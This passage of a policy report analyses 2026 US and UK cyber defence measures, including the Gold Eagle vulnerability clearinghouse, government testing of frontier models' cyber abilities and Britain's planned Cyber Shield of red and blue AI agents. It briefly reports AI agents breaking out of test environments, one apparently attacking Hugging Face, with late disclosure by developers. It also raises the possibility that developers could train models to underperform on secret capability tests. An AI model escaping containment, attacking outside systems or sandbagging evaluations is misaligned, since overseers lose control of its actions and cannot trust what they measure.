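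The strategy includes no funding, dates or numerical targets, and the White House left "action and resourcing" to later documents. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said it would be a high-level document, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that it contains no legal or operational details. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each pillar mirrors earlier government policy. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for university technology staff, points out that the administration had given no detailed plan for how CISA would meet its responsibilities with reduced capacity.

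### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

Executive Order 14306 kept two AI tasks, both due on 1 November 2025. Trump did not require a public report on either, and both are hard to judge from outside. An agency that considered most of its data confidential could satisfy the dataset task by releasing very little.

Progress on the AI-ISAC was slow. In February 2026, more than six months after the Action Plan, CISA's Nick Andersen called it "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials and companies were still discussing how to avoid duplicating what the private sector already had. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, had raised this concern in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping its role, but the concern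 is reasonable, since a water company that already receives warnings from its own sector's centre might gain little from a second source.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which includes a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and more help for infrastructure operators with AI defences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says the clearinghouse mirrors the AI-ISAC proposal. The two overlap, but the AI-ISAC was meant to share information about AI security threats, while the clearinghouse coordinates fixes for software flaws in general.

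CISA's role in this work had become uncertain by the autumn. The White House set up an AI task force that promised to ensure the government was protecting Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA was missing from public discussions of it. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA already has working relationships with many of those operators, and a new group would need time to build its own.

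## The June 2026 executive order and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three months after his cyber strategy and three days before NSPM-11. The strategy had no dates, but the order gave departments 30 or 60 days for almost every task. It also put the emphasis back on finding and fixing software flaws. Its main product is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws found with AI and tries to get them fixed.

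### Models that find flaws in bulk

Finding a serious flaw in widely used software used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In 2026 frontier models began to find such flaws in bulk. The main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company announced in April along with Project Glasswing, a coalition that uses the model for defence. OpenAI has its own coalition, called Daybreak.

Researchers and vendors had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the 2025 total, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

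The people who maintain the software have to handle all these reports. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that open-source developers, many of them volunteers, felt overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate. A false report wastes a maintainer's time, but an accurate one can take longer because somebody has to write and test a patch. Teams with similar models also tend to search the same popular programs, so a maintainer may receive several reports of the same flaw.

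Attackers can also use such models, for instance to identify the flaw that a new patch fixes. CISA (2026) warned in June that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

The order's clearinghouse is meant to sort the reports, and its scheme for early access to new models is meant to give defenders a head start.

### Federal systems and small operators

Section 2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with the government's own networks. Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War 30 days each to "prioritize the cyber defense" of the systems they oversee. He asked only for "appropriate and expeditious action" and did not mention AI, so it would be hard to show that they had failed.

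CISA's task was more specific. It had 30 days to issue binding operational directives and other guidance with three aims:

- speed up the defence of civilian federal systems
- set up or expand federal programmes and services that improve AI-enabled defensive tools
- make it easier for agencies, states, local authorities and infrastructure operators to obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

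A covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified testing. Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of the operators he meant.

CISA issued its directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June, about three weeks early. It tells civilian agencies to decide which flaws to fix first by checking whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and whether it would give the attacker control of the system. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must check whether someone has already broken in. The directive gave them 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting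 the new time limits.

The directive serves the first aim well but does little for the other two. None of the key actions in CISA's announcement involves supplying an AI tool, and a directive cannot bind a hospital or a bank.

A rural hospital gets most of its software from vendors and usually can't patch the code itself, so it's not obvious what it would do with a covered frontier model. The model could still find a forgotten remote login, or work out which of 40 vendor notices apply to the hospital's equipment. But someone would have to supervise it and act on the answers, and small operators have very little staff time for security. Trump also told CISA only to "facilitate access", not to pay for it. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would fund the expanded services for states and local authorities.

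Some states have started their own programmes. California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August to support vulnerability detection, network hardening and incident response across state systems and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

The rest of section 2 covers the clearinghouse, money and staff. The White House budget office had 30 days to find out whether existing federal grants could go to applicants developing AI for vulnerability detection. Such grants would speed up detection, which is already the fastest step. The government's personnel office had 60 days to widen the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists, which is more likely to help with repairs.

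### Early access to new models

Section 3 of the order deals with models before their release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, working with other officials, to set up a process with five steps:

1. The government runs classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber tasks, and the director of the NSA decides where the threshold for a covered frontier model lies.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold.
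3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model early to "trusted partners", whom it has chosen together with the government.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it likes.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Infrastructure operators therefore get a head start only during the fourth step, and Trump did not say how long that should last. Suppose an electricity company gets a model two weeks before everyone else and finds a serious flaw in its remote-access software on the second day. If the vendor needs three weeks to write a patch, attackers will have the model before the patch is ready. An industrial plant that can install updates only during a scheduled outage would need a head start of months.

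The choice of partners matters at least as much. The order's stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen infrastructure, but the order has no criteria for selecting partners. A community bank would probably gain more if its software supplier were a partner than if the bank were one itself, because the supplier can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Open-source maintainers can do the same for their users.

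#### The secret threshold

The government keeps both the tests and the threshold classified, with good reason. Attackers could learn from a published test which skills the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train a model to do badly on it. But outside researchers can't check whether the threshold is sensible, and developers can't tell how close their models are to it without asking.

Developers can choose whether to ask for an assessment, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that they cannot opt out of having the NSA assess their models, and that the NSA may not tell them the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all". The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers and regulators might treat a labelled model differently.

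The framework for cooperating with developers is unclassified but unpublished, according to The Next Web. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. This makes it hard for an infrastructure operator to find out how to become a trusted partner.

#### No licensing, but some compulsion

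Trump explicitly ruled out using section 3 to require companies to get a licence, permit or clearance before they develop or release a model. The practical advantages are that the scheme needed no new law and that developers can quickly fix a safety problem in a new version without waiting for an official's approval.

The clause restrains only that section, however, and the administration used other powers in the same month. Citing security worries, it forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline, then relaxed that order a few weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer might show the government its next model early to avoid a surprise suspension, or might hold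 back because the demonstration could cause one. Any defenders who had built security tools on either model also lost the use of them for several weeks.

According to the Congressional Research Service, voluntary coverage could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The Service also noted that participants may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and security tests. Developers with something to hide therefore have the most reason to decline. Congress could require tests before release, and the Service points to a 2025 bill that would do so for some models.

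### How Gold Eagle is meant to handle a flaw

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. It feeds the older Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), CISA's main tool for coordinated disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates VINCE with the government.

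Public descriptions of Gold Eagle omit many details, but the intended process is fairly clear. Suppose three companies with frontier models each find the same flaw in an open-source file-decompression program built into dozens of commercial products that hospitals and utilities use.

1. **Coordinating the search.** Ideally the three companies would not all have searched this program. Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate scanning so that some of them look at neglected software.
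2. **Report.** Each company submits what its model found.
3. **Validation.** Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and merges the three reports into one.
4. **Case.** If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, where the maintainers can discuss it in confidence.
5. **Ranking.** Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the flaw is compared with all the others.
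6. **Patch.** The maintainers, perhaps with help from those engineers, write and test a fix.
7. **Distribution.** Software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators receive the patch and advice on how soon to install it.

The middle steps are the best developed. CISA and the Treasury released the software for receiving, validating and merging reports on 14 August, a month after the launch (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The validation step suits automation because crash reports take little effort to check.

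Ranking is harder to check, because the urgency of a flaw in the unpacking program depends on who runs it, which the maintainers often don't know. A government body that works with banks, utilities and hospitals could supply this information, which is the most convincing reason for having a federal clearinghouse. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

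A senior White House official told reporters that, when Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a way to pass on vulnerabilities without leaking them. A store of unpatched flaws is extremely valuable to an attacker, and the Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating such data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

White House (2026) launch materials describe frontier AI as central to the programme, and the senior official said that closed models such as Mythos would help search for flaws. Gold Eagle is therefore best understood as a large pipeline in which frontier models find flaws, and people and other software deal with the results. Neither the order nor the launch statement specifies which steps a model may complete alone. CISA advises organisations to automate the ranking of flaws wherever possible, while the official at the launch described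 a team of engineers ranking them.

#### Open questions about participation

The administration did not name the companies taking part, although Anthropic has said it would join. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other gaps in the announcement, which does not explain how officials choose which software to test or how long participants must keep a flaw secret. The announcement also does not commit software developers to write patches or infrastructure owners to install them. A hospital, for example, could receive a warning and a patch but leave the patch uninstalled for a year.

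Gold Eagle also has competitors. The Linux Foundation runs a programme called Akrites, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, to help open-source projects find and handle flaws. The security vendor Chainguard has started a similar one called Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and other companies. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements such efforts. But if the three programmes don't exchange their lists of flaws, Gold Eagle will be another place to send duplicate reports, which it was intended to remove.

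Companies also worry about legal trouble if they tell the government about a flaw that has no fix. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former head of information security at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said the government had given little detail about the protections it was offering. He wanted companies that report in good faith to be explicitly protected.

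Most of the existing legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It limits companies' liability when they share information about threats and defences, protects them from antitrust claims for cooperating on security, and keeps regulators from using what they share against them. The act may not cover everything Gold Eagle does, and it has repeatedly come close to expiring. Congress extended it in February 2026 until the end of September, and the administration asked for a ten-year extension. By mid-November the expiry date was in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The senior official at the July briefing said that without the law Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley Rein's lawyers suggest contracts between the government and participants as a partial substitute, but these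 can't stop lawsuits from people who haven't signed them.

### Deadlines and results

All of the order's deadlines passed by 1 August. The table shows what the public can tell about each.

| Task | Lead | Due in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | No result appears to be public |
| Defend Pentagon systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | No result appears to be public |
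| Directives and guidance on federal systems, AI tools and small operators | CISA | 2 July | Patching directive issued 10 June |
| Clearinghouse | Treasury | 2 July | Announced 14 July, already operating; software released 14 August |
| Look for grant money | White House budget office | 2 July | No result appears to be public |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | No result appears to be public |
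| Classified tests and threshold | NSA | 1 August | Contents classified |
| Voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Finished on time, according to the White House; unpublished |

CISA's patching directive most clearly met its deadline. The White House announced the clearinghouse 12 days late, but it was already taking reports by then, so it may have met its deadline too. It is less clear whether the framework did. A White House official said it was complete by the deadline, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies travelled to Washington on 4 August to review what Forlini called the current draft.

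Meeting a deadline shows little about how well the clearinghouse works. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities, but it gave no numbers, and no count of flaws received, validated or fixed appears to have followed. Officials should be able to produce one, because a system that opens cases and merges duplicates has to keep records. The most useful figures would be the median time from a report to a working patch, and from the patch to its installation at, for instance, half of the affected utilities. Without the second figure, the clearinghouse could look successful while power companies remained exposed because they had not installed the patches.

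### Whether defenders can fix what the models find

The early record of Project Glasswing suggests that repairs lag far behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-discovered flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. On those figures, about 4 per cent of the reported flaws had a fix.

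The count is a fair criticism of any claim that finding flaws makes software safe. It is a less fair criticism of Anthropic, which can report a flaw in someone else's program but can't make the maintainers release a patch. Some of the reports may also have been recent, and some repairs may not have been recorded yet. Anthropic has supported Akrites and agreed to join Gold Eagle, both of which are meant to help maintainers with the backlog. A government project could have the same gap between reports and patches, and Gold Eagle's figures might look no better if officials published them.

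Installing patches is slow too. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA officials cited these figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches and acknowledged that defenders were "already struggling to keep up". These flaws had the strongest case for urgent repair, and the figures predate most of the surge in AI-found flaws.

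The government's response is to fix fewer vulnerabilities and choose them more carefully. VulnCheck found that the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so attackers may never use most of the 100,000. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". At one large agency that CISA examined before issuing its directive, only 1 per cent of flaws needed fixing within three days, and 60 per cent could wait until the next system upgrade.

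This is a sensible policy, and Gold Eagle's ranking of flaws fits it well. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so a steady exploitation rate of 1.4 per cent means about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of fewer than 700. Nobody knows in advance which flaws will be exploited. The clearest sign that a flaw is urgent is that someone has already exploited it, and by then the first victims have been attacked.

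Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. AI could make these deadlines more frequent, because the directive treats a flaw as more urgent when attackers can fully automate its use, and better models make automation easier. CISA says deferring minor flaws will free people to work on the urgent ones. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had checked with a few agencies beforehand whether the new time limits were feasible.

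Operators of industrial equipment can benefit less from this, because a plant that stops its machinery twice a year can't install a patch in three days, even if patches are ranked well. Gold Eagle could often help them most by distributing temporary protections, such as advice on which network connection to block until the next shutdown. The order mentions only patches, although the White House's broader promise of "remediation information" could include such advice.

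### Who carries out the plan

The order gives the Treasury the lead on the clearinghouse, although CISA already ran the disclosure system that handles the clearinghouse's cases. The Treasury works closely with banks, which are among the best-defended operators, while CISA works more with water companies, hospitals and local governments.

Neither has new money for the task. The White House says Gold Eagle uses the government's existing authorities and resources. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year, and that it was unclear which organisations should do the technical testing of models, or with what resources. Receiving and merging reports can be cheap once the software exists, but paying engineers to help volunteers write patches is expensive and doesn't get much cheaper with scale.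 A tight budget would therefore probably do the most harm to patch writing, which is already the slowest step.

CISA's staff cuts make this worse. In October, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from the cuts. During 2026 it also took on a new patching directive, new software for Gold Eagle and a growing volume of reports. Automation can handle some of this work, but someone at CISA will still need to call agencies that miss the three-day limit.

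The newest body involved is the White House task force on AI. Geller reported that Trump announced it on 4 October as the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that members also commissioned a report on AI risks at the meeting from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection are one of the report's three subjects.

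The task force has so far focused on sharing information rather than on defensive tools. On 12 November its members discussed how infrastructure operators could report AI-powered attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic and is now its vice chair, described progress on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Constantin connects the meeting to cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, including an OpenAI agent that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer. Some developers disclosed such incidents only weeks or months later.

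Better reporting would help Gold Eagle, because reports of real attacks are the best guide to which flaws matter. It would also require the task force to work with CISA, which receives many of those reports but has been missing from the public discussion of the group. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), released in late November, describes the administration's work as coordinated across the government. Giving CISA a visible role in the task force would be an easy way to support that description.

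CISA's own plans are more cautious about AI than the order is. The agency published its strategy for the next four years, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, on 26 October. According to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026), AI appears under the first pillar, where CISA promises to lead national work on securing new technologies, including "superintelligence" and quantum computing. This commitment is about protecting AI systems, which was also the main subject of the agency's 2023 roadmap.

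Two other CISA commitments could involve using AI for defence. The agency wants to work with operators to detect anomalies in operational technology, which is usually done with purpose-built models, and plans to invest in tools for real-time alerts and faster responses. It also intends to equip advisers in its ten regional offices to help with cyber and physical security. An adviser who visits a rural hospital and helps it install the most important patches may do more for it than access to a covered frontier model would, but such visits depend on having enough staff.

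## The UK's Cyber Shield plan

Britain is planning a national system of AI agents, which the NCSC calls Cyber Shield, that would find software flaws, fix them and deal with intruders with little human help. Much of the system doesn't exist yet. The NCSC published an outline on 7 July 2026, a week before the White House launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury promised £60 million for Cyber Shield in October.

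### From forecasting attacks to planning a defence

The NCSC's forecasts about AI mostly concern attackers. In 2025 the agency assessed how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* has since extended the outlook to 2028. According to its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, AI is highly likely to help hostile groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

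By 2028, attackers will probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure's legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which summarises a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive at the defence think tank. A tool that discovers new flaws does little about these known ones. If a vendor stopped supporting a controller ten years ago, its owner has to replace it or isolate it from the network. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" and says it wants urgent investment in resilience.

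In spring 2026 the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint post on using AI for cyber defence. AISI had recently published research showing that AI agents were making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three ways defenders can use AI: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating mitigation and response.

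Hardening is the easiest of these to check. Automated response is the riskiest, because software acts on alerts before anyone has confirmed them.

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* has since warned that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A criminal's agent that fails nine times out of ten still gets in on the tenth attempt, and if it crashes a server along the way, the victim bears the damage. But a hospital would switch off a defensive agent that broke one in ten of the machines it touched.

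### Three announcements in eleven weeks

Ministers introduced the idea before they had a design. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Dan Jarvis (2026) told the Glasgow conference on 22 April that Britain would need national-scale AI defences that could find and address vulnerabilities autonomously. He said the NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before, and that AI was finding flaws faster than any human team could patch them.

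GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May that the agency had drawn up a blueprint for using AI agents in "machine speed" cyber defence. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reported that the system would be operational within five years and would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. Newswav's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* described this only as a hope.

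The NCSC dropped any such date from its July outline, which promised to "test, iterate, scale" without a timeline, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. This is understandable for a project that depends on unsolved research, but it means the public cannot tell whether the project is late. If the five-year aim still holds, the full system would arrive in about 2031. The NCSC expects large-scale AI attacks on old infrastructure by 2028, so operators would have to rely on other defences for the first three years of those attacks.

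The agency argued that action was urgent because reconnaissance and searches for vulnerabilities that once took attackers weeks can now take minutes, leaving defenders less time to respond. According to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026), the agency also acknowledged that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks that covered every stage of an intrusion into a real-world system. That may have changed the same summer with the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face.

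### Red and blue agents

Security teams have long held exercises in which a red team attacks its employer's systems and a blue team defends them. Cyber Shield would give both jobs to AI agents, with red agents probing a network for weaknesses and blue agents defending it in real time.

Suppose an electricity company runs one of each on its office network. The exchange might go like this:

1. The red agent finds that a remote-access gateway still accepts the password of a contractor who left two years ago. It logs in to prove the point and stops there.
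2. The blue agent searches the logs to see whether anyone else has used that account.
3. It disables the account, which the company has authorised it to do without asking.
4. The red agent tries the password again and fails.
5. The blue agent reports the episode to the security team and sends a warning to agents at other electricity companies.

The fourth step is the best argument for pairing the agents, because it tests every repair immediately and the company doesn't have to rely on the blue agent's own report that the repair worked. However, if both agents run on the same frontier model, they may miss the same weaknesses. Using models from two developers would reduce this risk but cost more.

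The company should be much slower to run the red agent against its industrial controllers. Old controllers may fail when they receive unexpected traffic, so the test could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Testing against a copy of the plant's systems on a test bench would be safer.

The agents would take on these tasks in stages. They would start by identifying vulnerabilities and threats, then move on to automated fixing, and later to sharing insights and containing breaches, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. This order is sensible because a wrong repair can stop a service, which is worse than an engineer losing some time to a wrong report.

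### The six functions

The NCSC listed six functions that Cyber Shield needs. The Record reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some of the functions need significant research progress.

| Function | What the NCSC wants | State in late 2026 (partly inferred) |
|---|---|---|
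| 1. Reliable and explainable AI | AI that owners trust to make significant changes to live systems | Needs research |
| 2. Federated agents | Agents in separate organisations that can identify, trust and communicate with each other | Needs research |
| 3. Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Agents that find flaws and deal with them by themselves | Discovery is in use and under test; fully autonomous fixing doesn't exist |
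| 4. Coordinated detection and response | Agents that share what they learn and contain intruders | Warning services exist; containment by cooperating agents needs research |
| 5. National-level scanning | Automated checks of important British internet addresses for exposed vulnerabilities | Exists in some form |
| 6. National-level mitigation | Automatic measures on a national scale, such as blocking malicious domains | The blocking technique exists; using it this widely and quickly needs more work |

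The other five functions depend on the first to varying degrees. An operator who can't tell why an agent changed a firewall rule will have trouble deciding whether to keep the change.

"Federated" means that each organisation has its own agents, which cooperate without a central controller. The difficulty is deciding which messages from other agents to trust. For example, a bank's agent might tell a hospital's agent to block a certain address. A digital signature can prove that the message came from the bank's agent, but an attacker who has taken over that agent can sign messages too. The hospital's agent therefore needs evidence it can check for itself, such as a sample of the malicious traffic.

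The third function is half finished. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC in October that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. A cross-government pilot is also using frontier models to scan code. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports the 500 figure but not how many of the flaws have been fixed. Fixing flaws is harder to automate than finding them because a patch can break something else, and the person who knows what else depends on that code may work for a supplier.

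For the fourth function, the NCSC already has an Early Warning service that organisations can join. Someone still has to read each warning and act on it. Agents could remove that delay, but a false warning would then spread as fast as a true one. If agents at 50 organisations act on the same mistaken report, they could all cut off the same harmless supplier within seconds.

National scanning may be the most useful function in the short term. Many of the devices that attackers hit in American water systems in 2026 should never have been on the internet, and an external scan can often find such devices without a frontier model. Anyone can repeat the scan to check the result. However, it doesn't reach inside a network, so it would miss a weak password on an internal server or a controller connected to the wrong part of a plant.

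The last function, blocking domains, is a better candidate for automation than patching a hospital's servers, because officials can reverse a block in minutes once somebody complains, while undoing a patching mistake may take a night's work. Blocking still looks like the most dangerous function because one mistake could affect the whole country. If an automated service blocked 200 domains a day and was wrong about one in a thousand, it would block a legitimate domain about once every five days, and sooner or later it would block one that pharmacies use to receive prescriptions.

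### Who controls the agents

The organisations that own the systems would control the agents. ITPro reports that owners would also have to authorise the AI to make real-time changes. For example, a water company could let its blue agent disable user accounts but require an engineer's approval before the agent changes anything connected to a pump.

This arrangement leaves the decision to the people who know what each machine does, but protection would vary a great deal. A cautious owner might allow its agents only to send alerts, and a small one might accept the supplier's recommended settings because nobody on its staff can judge them.

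Accounts of the July outline differ on who would control the agents at national level. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes agents that run national operations under the control of individual organisations. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), the agents can act on behalf of the UK or under an organisation's authority, within limits that owners, government bodies or regulators might set.

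The difference would matter in an emergency. For example, the NCSC might want every hospital to disconnect a certain brand of remote-access device when one hospital depends on that device to reach its off-site radiologists. Under the first arrangement, the hospital can refuse. Under the second, a regulator might already have set a rule that lets the agent disconnect it anyway. Somebody will need to decide which arrangement applies, and who pays for the damage, before hospitals sign up.

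Cyber Shield also goes well beyond the advice Britain and its allies had given ten weeks earlier to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Its first function calls for AI that can make "significant real-time changes". The plan and the advice are compatible only if agents start with small tasks and get wider permissions as they pass tests, which would fit the NCSC's staged approach. But the agency doesn't appear to have published the test results that would justify each increase in permissions. For example, before letting an agent make changes unsupervised, a system's owner would want to know how many of its last thousand changes were wrong.

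### Frontier models inside a sovereign system

SecurityWeek quotes Cyber Shield's purpose as "using frontier AI to identify, reduce and resolve our national cyber risk", and the NCSC intends to deliver it with leading frontier AI developers, cyber defence organisations and academia. Some functions, such as scanning internet addresses and blocking known domains, could run on simpler software. Cyber Shield would therefore probably be a set of pipelines and agents, with frontier models used for tasks that need judgement.

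This is consistent with Jarvis's speech in April, in which he asked frontier companies to develop AI for national cyber defence jointly with the government. Under his proposal, the government would contribute classified intelligence about threats, and the companies would contribute engineers and commercial speed. He did say that Britain would not secure its critical infrastructure "simply by purchasing off-the-shelf vendor solutions", but he was objecting to finished products, and he described the companies' commercial tools as highly valuable for the broader economy.

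The British plan is based on the assumption that critical infrastructure needs a custom-made system, whereas President Trump expressed a preference for commercial products in NSPM-11. A custom-made system could fit better, particularly in its controls over what agents may do, but it will take longer, and the government will have to maintain a system that no other customer uses. The NCSC hopes to move later to what it calls commercially scalable solutions, which would spread some of that cost.

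The meaning of "sovereign" is less clear. The strongest public models come from American companies, so a system that uses the best available model will probably depend on at least one of them. "Sovereign" makes more sense as a claim that Britain would control the system by owning the software around the model, holding the data and deciding what the agents may do.

Even that kind of control does not prevent the US government from cutting off a model. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline for several weeks. If British hospitals' agents had been running on one of those models through Anthropic's cloud, that decision could have disabled them. As with the Pentagon, the safeguards are a copy of the model on the government's own machines or a second model that has already passed the same tests.

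Narayan argued for domestic technology in October. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," he said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The word "entirely" means his statement does not rule out foreign models.

### Whether organisations could use it

Security practitioners mostly welcomed the plan but doubted that organisations were ready for it. Many of those quoted in the press work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in how the government spends money. Their objections are still worth taking seriously because they see how networks fail.

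Michael Adjei of Illumio, which makes software for isolating parts of a network, told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. For example, a hospital that can restart its records system only on Sunday nights would have to wait until then to install a patch, even if an AI agent wrote it in minutes. Adjei also worried that public bodies and infrastructure operators couldn't sustain the cost.

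Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether a large-scale scanner's findings would be ranked and fixed or would "simply disappear into the abyss". Project Glasswing's long list of reported but unfixed flaws suggests that the latter is a real possibility.

Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, made the most fundamental objection: many breaches come from failures of process or configuration that he thinks an AI agent wouldn't flag. His team breaks into clients' networks to find weaknesses, and commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor authentication, little monitoring and incorrect settings. He thinks organisations should concentrate on the basics, since sophisticated AI attacks don't usually cause today's breaches.

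Jepson is right about where organisations should start, but he may underestimate the agents. The red agent in the electricity company's network found an old password that nobody had cancelled, and checking thousands of accounts for this kind of mistake is tedious work that software does well. But an agent can't make a company's directors pay for new equipment, or persuade a surgeon to accept a slower login. Pete Luban of AttackIQ, which tests security controls, said that advanced defences won't mean much if preventable weaknesses stay open, but that security teams also can't wait until AI attacks mature before they adapt.

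In its reply, the NCSC concedes some points. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the plan "faces significant delivery challenges" and that the government could not build or run the system alone. The agency agrees that many organisations don't meet the aims of its Cyber Assessment Framework, and says the agents will need good foundations in data, identity and security.

The government addressed the basics in a separate scheme, the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which ministers launched with 60 founding signatories on the day the NCSC published the outline. Signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the Early Warning service and require basic security certification from their suppliers. The pledge is voluntary, although Kevin Curran of Ulster University told SecurityWeek he expects regulation to follow. Sixty companies is a small start, and the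 organisations that most need to improve are probably the least likely to sign.

### Money and progress since July

Cyber Shield got its money on 24 October, when the Treasury announced several AI security measures ahead of the Budget. The main items for cyber defence were:

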